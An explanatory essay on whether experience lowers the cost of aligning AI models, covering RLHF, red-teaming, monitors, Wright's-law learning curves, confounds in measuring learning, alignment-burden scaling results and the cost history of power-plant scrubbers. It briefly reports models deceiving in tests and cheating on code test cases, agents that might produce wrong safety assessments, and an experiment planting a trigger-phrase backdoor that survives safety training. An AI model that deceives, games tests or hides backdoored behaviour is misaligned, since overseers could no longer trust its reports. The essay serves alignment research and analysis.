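# Does practice make AI alignment techniques cheaper? The evidence

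## What alignment costs, and the claim that practice lowers it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. In its main training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After that training alone, it will continue more or less any text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. Turning it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests takes additional money, computing power and time. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever extra a developer spends or gives up to make a system behave as intended, compared with an otherwise similar system without that work.

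The size of the alignment tax matters because a developer that pays a large one may lose customers to a rival that skips the work. *Alignment tax*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system; with the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys everything useful about it. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are for companies and governments to become willing to pay the tax, or for researchers to reduce it. Practice might reduce the tax. Aircraft and solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them, and developers have now aligned many generations of models. Finding out whether practice has lowered their costs too requires knowing what those costs include.

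### What the money buys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Paid workers write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer the workers will choose, and the main model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This takes human labels, engineers' time and computing power, and because the steps run one after another, it also takes months.

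Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults before others do. It relies on skilled people, whose time is scarce and who may need hours of trial and error to get past a single safeguard. Developers also use models to attack other models, which shifts some of the cost from wages to computing power.

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that measure a model's capabilities or behavior. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes building these suites from a measurement goal, often with a particular threat in mind, and running them throughout training and deployment. The tests take staff time to write and computing power to run. Staff have to keep writing them because OpenAI extends its suites as models gain abilities and people find new uses for the models.

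Researchers use interpretability tools to study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers search these for patterns that correspond to concepts or to behavior such as lying. Most of the expense is in the research and the computing power needed to build the tools. Using one can cost very little. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads activations, which the model computes anyway.

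A monitor reads a model's outputs, reasoning text or internal states during use and flags misconduct. It runs on every exchange, so the natural measure is overhead, the extra computing power as a percentage of what the monitored work uses. People also have to review what the monitor flags, and blocking a harmless request inconveniences the user.

### Three taxes

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. A development tax is the researchers' effort, computing power and pay for human labellers needed to align the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one fit to release.

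Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance in money, based on the extra computing power needed to make up for it. A weaker model can often match a stronger one by answering several times and keeping the best answer. The tax is the percentage of extra computing power the aligned model needs at inference, when it answers users, to match the unaligned one. A model that must always generate two answers instead of one has a tax of 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of its tasks, Leike multiplied four by 10% and got 40%.

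The two calculations count answers differently. In the last example, 90 of every 100 tasks take one answer and ten take four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100, a tax of 30%. The tax is 40% only if the model answers every task once, then discards ten of those answers and draws four new ones to replace each.

The tax a developer can bear depends on the setting. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch supplier. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used, though Leike pointed out that the products also differed in other ways. A much larger tax may be tolerable for systems that aren't sold to customers. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for the next model, and the computing for that research would come to 1% of the model's development cost without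 a tax. A 1,000% tax on the research would raise that to only 11%.

Leike reported that the delay from alignment work had shrunk. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the RLHF pipeline took about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three, because it could reuse much of its data and code. Experience appears to have shortened the delay, but the evidence is one insider's recollection, and "pretty good" is not a fixed standard. Leike also did not expect the saving to last, since more capable models would need different techniques, especially for tasks whose results people struggle to judge. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which is optimistic on the whole, lists problems that came with a later and much heavier use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, and Anthropic's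 Claude 3.7 Sonnet started cheating on the test cases for its code.

### Starting early or waiting

Economists call the general idea learning by doing. A firm that has built a thousand of something builds the next one more cheaply, and a learning curve relates the cost of each unit to the number produced so far. In the 1990s the idea became central to a dispute over when to cut carbon emissions. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds argued in 1996 for modest cuts at first, because later technology would make the same cuts cheaper. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade argued the same year that early cuts help create the cheaper technology, so waiting also delays the savings. *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, gives another reason for early cuts, which is to keep a strict ceiling within reach in case it proves necessary.

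People make the same argument about AI. In *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025), AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, predicts that early investment will reduce the overhead of alignment as it reduced the price of solar power, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It mostly credits research and development for the fall in solar prices, which would be a reason to fund research early but would leave open whether people learn anything from practice. OpenAI emphasizes use instead, saying that developers make the next system safe by releasing each one and learning from it.

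Whether the price of alignment work falls because of practice or for some other reason determines when a developer should do the work. Suppose a developer has ten alignment jobs to finish over two years, at $100,000 each in the first year. It does five, finds that the price has dropped to $50,000, and does the other five, spending $750,000 in total. Its accounts don't show why the price dropped. If it dropped because the staff had done five jobs already, starting early saved $250,000, since putting everything off would have meant ten jobs at the full price. If the price would have dropped anyway, perhaps because a supplier released better software, starting early wasted $250,000, since all ten jobs would have cost $500,000 in the second year.

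Goulder (2004), in *Induced technological change and climate policy*, traces much of the confusion in the climate debate to a failure to distinguish technical progress that happens under business as usual from progress that happens only because of a policy. An argument for acting early needs the second kind. Manne and Richels, for instance, assumed in a 2002 model that the cost of generating electricity drops by 20% with every doubling of cumulative experience. The learning cut the cost of meeting a climate target by 42% or 72%, depending on how low they allowed electricity costs to go. But as Goulder notes, their comparison includes both the learning that the policy causes and the learning that would have happened without it, so neither figure shows how much the policy's own learning contributed.

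Even when practice does cause the fall in cost, the case for acting early is weaker than it sounds. In *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, Goulder and Mathai (2000) found that if knowledge comes from research, it is better to shift some emissions cuts into the future, because research spending lowers the cost of later cuts and the cuts themselves do not. If knowledge comes from doing, cheaper cuts later are a reason to wait, but present cuts are a reason to act now because they lower those later costs. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. In their simulations, learning by doing had a very weak effect on timing, and the best path had cuts growing over time in every case. However, none of the simulations that Goulder reviewed showed that it was best to do nothing at first.

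In any industry, it is hard to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of outside progress. William Nordhaus's *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009) shows that the usual statistical estimates tend to overstate how much learning from experience lowers costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided part of this difficulty by studying American production in the Second World War, when military need rather than falling prices drove demand. They found that experience and outside progress contributed about equally.

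AI itself is the most likely way for alignment to become cheaper even for developers that don't practise it. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic had AI agents carry out the training that corrects common alignment failures such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If that continues, a developer with no practice may one day hire the same cheap AI labour as one with ten years' experience. Practice would still contribute to these savings, because the agents build on methods and tests that people worked out by practising.

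Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason not to count on it. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even without intending sabotage. Producing such assessments with less effort would not be progress. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord gave reasons for working both earlier and later. He argued that work done long before a danger arrives is harder to target because less is known about the danger, but that work that sets a direction or helps the field grow is more valuable when done early.

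The climate analogy also fails in one respect, because cutting emissions early endangers nobody, whereas practice in aligning a powerful model requires somebody to have built one, which could be dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic theory paper, studies a related trade-off: scaling up a technology reveals its effects but risks spreading something dangerous irreversibly, while waiting also reveals them but delays the gains. The paper is about learning a technology's harms and benefits, not the resources needed to make it safe, but anyone who recommends practice on frontier models takes on the same risk.

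### Four things that "cheaper" can mean

Claims that alignment is getting cheaper conflate at least four quantities. The first and narrowest is the cost per unit of work, such as one human label, one hour of red-teaming, or one monitored exchange. The second is the cost of reaching a fixed safety target, meaning a stated test and a tolerated failure rate that stay the same from year to year. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) calls this the alignment burden and defines it as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a given model to the target. The third is the developer's total safety spending, and the fourth is that total as a share of the developer's whole budget.

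An invented example shows how much they can diverge. A developer aligns two models in succession, using only human labels. It aims for a 1% failure rate on some test for the first model. The second model is more capable and could do more damage, so the developer lowers the target to 0.1%.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one label | $10 | $5 |
| Labels needed for the 1% target | 100,000 | 160,000 |
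| Cost at the 1% target | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Labels the developer buys | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Total safety spending | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Whole development budget | $20 million | $100 million |
| Safety's share of the budget | 5% | 3% |

The price of a label has halved, the cost of reaching the old target has fallen by a fifth, total spending has tripled, and safety's share has shrunk. A company could choose any of these figures for a press release. If the second model had needed 250,000 labels to reach the old target instead of 160,000, the cost of reaching it would have risen by a quarter, even though each label cost half as much.

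Developers do tighten their targets. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), thinks that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Experience can also uncover work that nobody had planned for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, which made the system safer but added to the work of aligning it.

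Safety's share is the easiest of the four to misread. Leike guessed that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, did not depend on the size of the model. If so, the share falls whenever a developer builds a bigger model, even if nobody has learned anything. Canale found a milder version of the same pattern in small text classifiers, where the computing power needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much, while the computing power for its main training grew even faster. The pattern differed for other risks, and the effort needed to correct false answers in another family of models hardly changed with size. Canale compared models of different sizes rather than teams with different amounts of experience, so these results don't show what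 effect practice has.

Of the four, cost at a fixed target is closest to what people mean when they ask whether alignment gets cheaper with practice. Unit costs are much easier to find, but they answer that question only if the amount of work per model stays the same.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Some researchers object to the word "tax". A raw pretrained model is awkward to use because it has not been trained to help anyone, and alignment training makes it a better product. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples to follow. On such tasks the performance tax is negative, because a customer would have to use much more computing power to get equally good answers from the unaligned model, and might never get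 them. AE Studio concludes more broadly that competition forces the leading companies to use RLHF, whatever they think about safety. It lists ten other papers in which similar techniques improved performance, but does not claim that every technique will.

The reply is that a technique that helps sales no longer counts as a tax, because companies buy it as product development and "tax" then refers only to the safety work that remains. The size of the tax also depends on the baseline. RLHF is well worth its cost when compared with a raw pretrained model, but training a model to refuse may still impose a tax compared with using RLHF only to make the same model helpful. Leike concedes that the InstructGPT comparison leaves out content restrictions. Opportunity cost matters too: if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere, the developer has paid a tax even though the product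 improved.

I find little disagreement about facts in this exchange.

The disagreement is about accounting, and it affects any attempt to measure learning. RLHF is a joint cost, meaning that it serves both safety and capability, so a company can record it under either. If the company moves RLHF from the safety budget to the product budget, recorded safety spending falls even though nobody has become more efficient. The average cost of the techniques left in the safety budget may rise at the same time, because the ones that paid for themselves are no longer counted there. Cost data collected over several years can show learning only if the rule for splitting joint costs stays the same throughout.

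## How a learning curve for alignment costs could be measured

A developer that kept its accounts consistently could plot what it spends to reach a fixed safety target against the amount of alignment work it has done so far. The curve that economists would fit to those points comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that an airframe took less labour to build the more of them a factory had already built. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, gives the relation as labour hours proportional to N^(-1/3) for the Nth airframe. Economists call the general version Wright's law:

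C(x) = C1 x^(-b)

Here x is cumulative experience, C(x) is the cost of a unit at that level of experience, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x always multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). The learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as the relative cost reduction after each doubling, is therefore 1 - 2^(-b). Wright's exponent of one third gives a learning rate of about 21%. For minerals and fossil fuels, the exponent is mostly close to zero, so their costs barely fall with experience.

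At a learning rate of 20%, costs fall by 20% each time a team's cumulative practice doubles. A team that has aligned two models must align two more to get the next 20% saving, while a team that has aligned 20 must align another 20. An experienced team should therefore expect little visible saving from one more model, even if the learning curve holds exactly.

*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) brought Wright's finding into the theory of economic growth. Economists such as Robert Solow had treated technical progress as a result of time passing. Arrow called such projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to adjust. From a survey of theories of learning, Arrow also concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones.

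### What to count

An alignment team has to decide what counts as one unit of output, whereas an aircraft maker can simply count airframes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered cost and production records for 62 technologies, including only those whose records kept the same functional unit throughout. They still worried about comparability, since a transistor in a modern chip does a different job from an early one sold singly. "One aligned model" is a poor unit for the same reason, because each model differs from the last in size and abilities. A better unit is bringing a model of a stated size to a stated alignment target. For a monitor, checking one exchange of a stated length would be a suitable unit.

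The target needs more than a tolerated failure rate, or a model could meet it by refusing everything. Canale adds a maximum rate of refusing harmless requests and a maximum loss of capability. Safety itself still has to be checked, because otherwise a safeguard that stopped working would appear on the learning curve as a fall in cost. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies altered to stop refusing, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages. A judge model picked the more helpful answer, and the "safety cost" was the share of cases in which it preferred the altered copy. One model, Qwen3, had a low safety cost in certain languages because its safeguards were failing to engage in them.

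A fixed test can also become easier for reasons unrelated to alignment. The training data for new models may include its questions, or the models may detect that they are being tested. An attacker of fixed strength finds a smaller share of failures as models get stronger, so later models look cheaper to fix than they are. Canale proposes running two attackers, one that stays the same and one that gets stronger with the model, and treating the gap between their results as the part of the trend due to the evaluator.

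Cost can mean staff hours, computing power, money or lost capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of implementing a technique as part of the alignment tax, since developers are less likely to adopt something awkward. Hours and computing power are the safest choices because they don't change with wages or chip prices. Lost capability fits Wright's law poorly because it can be zero or negative, while a power law is always positive.

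A learning curve also needs a measure of experience. Labels collected, exchanges monitored and models aligned are easy to count, but if Arrow is right about new problems, a team learns much less from its ten-millionth label than from its first model with a new kind of failure. A new company may also start with experience that its staff gained elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate such prior experience in their wartime data. American factories built 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters during the war, and the researchers credited them with 136 more at the start, because the country had built about a fifth as many planes before the war as during it. Changing such estimates changed the results, often in favour of outside progress. When the researchers let old experience fade with time, the results again tended to favour outside progress, but only slightly.

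Deciding whose experience to count is harder. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips and found an average learning rate of 20%. A firm learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip made by another firm. Little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips. The effect was marginally significant in two generations and absent in the other five. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found a similar learning rate of about 22% in more recent data, but more carry-over between technologies in the same factory. Their estimate of the effect of experience was much smaller when they left out learning across borders.

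If lessons from one AI model don't carry over to the next, costs will fall while a team works on each model and jump when it starts a new one, as with successive generations of chips. A smooth curve through yearly averages would miss these jumps.

The last choice is the unaligned baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes the pretrained model's score on general tests and subtracts its score after safety training. Yoon and colleagues object that ordinary test questions rarely set off a model's safeguards, so the difference in scores mostly reflects side effects such as forgetting. Their altered copies, which have their refusals removed, come closer to isolating the safeguard but are not quite the same as models that never learned to refuse. Yoon and colleagues therefore also ran safety training from scratch on matched models.

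Either baseline may become hard to obtain. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic data to a model's main training to improve its behavior. A developer that uses this method has no unaligned version to compare with unless it pays for a second main training run.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs a monitor over its model's work and measures the overhead each time its cumulative experience doubles. The figures here are invented. The work initially costs $1,000 in computing power, and the price of computing halves with each doubling.

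| Cumulative experience | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead for the same checks | 20% | 16% | 12.8% | 10.24% |
| Cost of those checks in dollars | $200 | $80 | $32 | $12.80 |
| Overhead if the necessary checking grows 1.3-fold per doubling | 20% | 20.8% | 21.6% | 22.5% |

The top row follows Wright's law with a learning rate of 20%. Each figure is 0.8 times the one before, so 2^(-b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

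In dollars, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8 because of learning and by 0.5 because computing gets cheaper, for a combined factor of 0.4. Fitting Wright's law to the dollar costs would therefore give a learning rate of 60% and an exponent of 1.32, of which 1 comes from falling chip prices.

Real prices may fall faster than this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A monitor that always does the same job needs only a fixed level of capability, so the cost of running it could fall by 80% to 90% a year even if its owners learned nothing. If their experience doubled every year, they would seem to have a learning rate of 80% to 90%.

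Measuring overhead instead of dollars removes the effect of chip prices, because the monitor and the monitored model run on the same chips. It doesn't remove the effect of better small models. Part of the decline that Epoch AI describes comes from small models catching up with older large ones, and a monitor that needs a tenth of the computing power has a tenth of the overhead, even if the improvement didn't come from alignment work. The percentage overhead also falls if the monitored model gets bigger and the monitor stays the same.

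The bottom row of the table has the opposite problem. More capable models may need more checking to reach the same target. If the amount of checking grows 1.3-fold per doubling, overhead changes by a factor of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, a rise of about 4% each time. Without learning, overhead would have reached 44% by the last column instead of 22.5%, but the developer might see the rise and conclude that it had learned nothing from practice.

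### Practice or the passage of time

If the four measurements in the table were taken a year apart, overhead fell by 20% with every doubling of experience and also by 20% every year. The measurements fit both patterns perfectly, so they can't show whether experience or the passage of time lowered overhead. The decline is a reason to start early only if it came from experience.

Costs can follow Wright's law even when practice does nothing to lower them. Suppose cost falls with time as e^(-mt) for unrelated reasons, while cumulative experience x grows as e^(gt). Cost is then proportional to x^(-m/g), which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, and that the fitted exponents closely matched m/g. Wright's law gave the best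 forecasts, but a simple exponential decline with time did nearly as well.

Fluctuations in output help less than one might hope, because cumulative experience is a running total that a busy or quiet quarter barely changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when production grows randomly around a trend, cumulative production is much smoother than production itself and hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

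The obvious remedy is to include both time and experience in the equation and estimate the effect of each on cost. Nagy and colleagues tried such a model, taken from Nordhaus. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from their comparison, which suggests that it had fitted noise.

Nordhaus's own paper, *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, raises a further difficulty, which is that cheaper products sell more. Experience then grows because costs fell, as well as the other way round. In the version of the model that Lafond and colleagues set out, a regression of cost on experience alone returns an exponent of

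(a + bd) / (d + ea)

where b is the true exponent, a is the yearly rate of outside progress, d is the yearly growth in use that would occur at constant prices, and e is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With no outside progress the formula gives b, as it should. With outside progress of 10% a year, growth in use of 20%, an e of 1 and a true exponent of 0.1, it gives 0.4. The true learning rate is 7%, and the regression reports 24%. Alignment is open to the same error, because a developer whose monitor has become cheap will probably run it on more of its traffic.

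At least five things besides practice change as developers gain experience:

- Hardware prices fall, which lowers any cost in dollars.
- Models grow, which usually raises the absolute amount of alignment work and lowers its share of the budget.
- New methods appear. A team may have found a method through its own practice or read about it in somebody else's paper.
- AI systems take over labelling, test writing and red-teaming. Staff hours then fall even if the staff have learned nothing, so the cost has to include the computing power those systems use.
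- Targets change. A stricter target hides learning, and a looser one imitates it.

### A regression, and some comparisons that would help

With records from several developers, a regression could deal with most of that list:

log C_it = k_i + T_t - b log X_it + α log N_it + θ M_it + error

C_it is the computing power or staff time that developer i needs in quarter t to bring a model to the fixed target. X_it is the developer's own cumulative experience, N_it is the size of the model, and M_it is the method the developer used. The constant k_i accounts for lasting differences between developers, such as the quality of their engineers. T_t is a constant for each quarter that accounts for whatever affects every developer at once, including published research and AI labour that anyone can hire. If one developer had better AI labour than its rivals, that would require another variable.

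Both including and omitting the method variable can bias the estimate of b. If practice led a team to its new method, holding the method constant excludes that learning from the estimate. But if the method came from outside, leaving the variable out attributes the method's effect to practice. Estimating b both ways would at least give a range.

The quarterly constants also have a drawback. Anything the whole industry learns from its combined practice reaches everybody at about the same time, so it is counted in T_t along with cheaper tools. The estimate of b then covers only the lessons a developer keeps to itself. This is the right figure for a company deciding whether to practise, but it is too low for a government deciding whether to make the whole industry start early.

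Lafond and colleagues fitted similar equations to wartime production. Across 523 military products, adding a time trend lowered the exponent on experience from 0.098 to 0.055, which cut the learning rate from 6.6% to 3.7%. Time accounted for about 60% of the fall in cost for these products, 54% in a set of contract prices, and a third in records of labour hours, most of which came from aircraft plants. They could separate the effects of time and experience because war production surged and then dropped. Ford built 400 M-20 armored cars in September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, yet the hours per car kept falling more or less continuously.

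Even without the time trend, the exponent is hard to estimate precisely. Canale calculates how accurate data must be to fit a power law, and the same calculation applies whether the horizontal axis shows model size or experience. With five measurements spread evenly over a hundredfold range, the scatter in cost must stay within about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1. If the true exponent is 0.32, the estimated learning rate could still be anywhere from 14% to 25%. A developer whose experience has grown only eightfold would need to keep the scatter to about 5% for the same precision.

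Comparing late entrants with veterans separates the effect of practice from the effect of time. Two developers that align similar models to the same target in the same quarter have access to the same chips and papers, so if practice matters, the veteran's costs should be lower. But a study could find almost no advantage for veterans even where learning is strong, because newcomers also benefit from other firms' work. Suppose a veteran has done a tenth of the industry's alignment work, a newcomer has done none, and, as in Irwin and Klenow's semiconductor study, other firms' work counts for a third as much as one's own. In units of the veteran's own work, the veteran has an effective experience of 1 + 9/3 = 4, and the newcomer has 10/3, or about 3.3. With an exponent of 0.32, which means that costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience, the veteran's costs are only about 6% lower.

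Researchers could also use events that change a developer's experience independently of the passage of time. A law might force some companies to monitor more than they would have chosen, as the war forced Ford to build armored cars. An experienced team might leave, taking its knowledge with it. Within one company, researchers could compare a risk that staff have corrected for years with one they have just begun to correct, although the newer risk may simply be harder to correct.

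The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned engineers to practise on several models or on none, then timed both groups on the same new model. Psychologists have long measured how practice affects tasks such as reading inverted text, where, as Lafond and colleagues note, the direction of causation is clear. An experiment with engineers would miss whatever a company learns over years, but it would separate the effect of practice from the effects of better chips and newer papers.

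### Measurements across model sizes

The closest existing measurements put model size, not experience, on the horizontal axis. Canale, who found no earlier paper that had measured this directly, proposes a separate power law for each kind of risk:

B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r)

B_r is the alignment burden for risk r, and a_r sets its overall level. N is the model's capability, usually measured by its number of parameters. The exponent α_r determines how fast the burden grows with N. If the developer's budget is proportional to N, the burden's share of that budget falls as N grows when α_r is below 1 and rises when α_r is above 1.

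Canale gives three ways to measure the burden. The first is the number of distinct failures that a fixed red-teaming procedure finds on a fixed budget. The second is the amount of safety-training data or computing power needed to reach the target. The third is the capability the model has lost by the time it reaches the target. Each can mislead, since a weak red team finds few failures even when there are many, and a poor training recipe inflates the other two measures. Canale's own experiments use only the second measure.

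| Risk | Models | Exponent for computing power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, 8 sizes | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes | -0.05 | -0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated dispositions | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, with added runs | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

The classifier result comes from a reanalysis of public data from experiments by Howe and colleagues. In each round of training, an automated attack searched for text that fooled the classifier, and the classifier then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. Holding attacks to a 10% success rate, while keeping accuracy on clean text within two points of its starting value, took about 0.3% of the computing power used in main training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. When the classifiers trained against a weaker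 attack instead, no model reached the target, so the exponent depends on the method as much as on the risk. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, which probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low.

For the other three risks, Canale did the training, using one recipe for every model size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered two-choice questions and received small batches of corrective examples until it met the target. False answers had to fall to 10%, and answers showing risky dispositions, such as a wish for power, to 5%. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever view the user has stated, the limit was 55%, against a reference level of 50%. Canale fixed the rules in advance. The exponent's interval, made wider than the one in the table to allow for several tests at once, had to lie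 wholly on one side of a margin around 1. By this test, the training needed to correct false answers and risky dispositions grew more slowly than the budget. The result for sycophancy was undetermined. Its exponent was 0.89 under the original plan, with a wide interval of 0.52 to 1.27, and two more runs at the largest size moved it to 0.83, which was still inconclusive.

The favourable results are weaker than they first appear. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had almost reached the 10% target already. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1. For dispositions, the burden grew faster among the larger models, and at 72 billion parameters it may have been growing as fast as the budget. A repeat on the Qwen3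 family gave exponents of -0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions, but without the smallest model the exponent for dispositions was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

Canale also tested a harder case by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior tied to a trigger phrase, in five of the models. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every model size. When the training left the trigger out, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and Canale could not estimate an exponent. Knowing what to look for mattered far more here than model size, and a team could plausibly gain that kind of knowledge from experience.

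The burden measured in these experiments covers only corrective training. It excludes evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of the GPU time in the runs on models of 3 billion parameters or more. Canale also did not count the work of finding the failures. A team might get much faster at both without changing the measured burden.

### Putting size and practice together

Canale's exponents describe the same method applied to a bigger model. An exponent of 0.48 for size therefore doesn't show whether a team's experience makes the same job cheaper the next time, which is what a learning curve measures.

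The two laws can still fit into one equation. Canale notes that progress in methods can lower a_r or change α_r. If practice only lowers the level, and does so according to Wright's law, then

B_r(N, x) = A_r N^(α_r) x^(-b)

where A_r is the burden for a model of size 1 at experience 1. Take the exponent of 0.48 for dispositions and the invented learning rate of 20%. If models grow tenfold while experience doubles, size multiplies the burden by 3.0 and practice by 0.8, so the work grows about 2.4-fold. As a share of a budget that also grew tenfold, it falls by about three quarters. For the work itself to shrink, models would have to grow by less than about 1.6-fold per doubling of experience. The 1.3-fold growth in necessary checking in the worked example corresponds to models that grow about 1.7-fold.

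Practice might also change the exponent. A team that learned to find failures with small models and apply the fixes to large ones would lower α_r. The saving would then grow with model size, so a single value of b could not describe it.

The equation is hard to estimate because a developer's models get bigger as its experience accumulates. A company that looked only at its flagship models would see the burden rise or fall but could not tell how much of the change was due to size. However, many developers release models in several sizes at once. Comparing sizes within one release gives α_r with experience held constant, and comparing models of the same size across releases then gives the effect of everything else that changed between them. Because practice is only one of those changes, separating its effect from progress that would have happened anyway still requires data from other developers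 or an experiment.

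## What happened to costs in other safety technologies

Some older industries have decades of cost records for equipment whose only purpose is to prevent harm. These records are a better guide to alignment than those for solar panels or batteries, which customers want for their own sake. A power company earns nothing by cleaning its exhaust gas, so it usually does so only when a government requires it.

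### Scrubbers and catalysts

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain. A wet scrubber brings the exhaust gas into contact with a limestone slurry, which captures the sulphur dioxide in a solid that the plant sells as gypsum or dumps. In selective catalytic reduction, the plant adds ammonia to the exhaust gas, and a catalyst helps the ammonia turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

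*Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) estimated learning curves for both. It compared the cost of doing the same job over time, as a study of alignment costs would also have to do. For scrubbers, the job was to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide at a new 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur. The Tennessee Valley Authority, and later the Electric Power Research Institute, had repeatedly estimated the cost of such systems since the 1970s, using consistent assumptions. The study corrected for small remaining differences with a computer model of a power plant, then plotted the costs against the capacity installed worldwide.

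The table adds starting costs from *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004) and a revised running-cost figure from *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007).

| | Scrubbers | Catalytic reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed job | Remove 90% of sulphur dioxide | Remove 80% of nitrogen oxides |
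| Construction cost at the start, in 1997 dollars | $254 per kilowatt (1976) | $105 per kilowatt (1983) |
| Learning rate for construction | 11% | 12% |
| Learning rate for running costs | 22% | 28%, later revised to 13% |

At a learning rate of 11%, halving the cost takes six doublings of the world's capacity, a 64-fold increase. The rate is uncertain because the scrubber curve is based on a small number of cost studies and accounts for 79% of the variation in them.

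The running costs are weaker evidence because they are engineers' estimates for new plants, not what owners later paid. For catalytic reduction, expected running costs fell by more than 80% over 13 years. The earliest studies mostly used manufacturers' guarantees of catalyst life, typically one year for American coal plants. Later estimates of catalyst life were more than four times as long as the early ones, so some of the apparent learning was the discovery that the first assumption had been too cautious.

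Practice was only one cause of the falling costs. The price of catalysts halved during the 1990s, though the main metals in them got no cheaper, and Rubin and colleagues credit better manufacturing methods and competition between suppliers. They attribute the fall in scrubber costs mainly to innovation, much of it from sustained research programmes. The best evidence of learning from practice comes from American plants that had run a scrubber for at least 12 years, where operating labour costs fell by 20% each time experience doubled.

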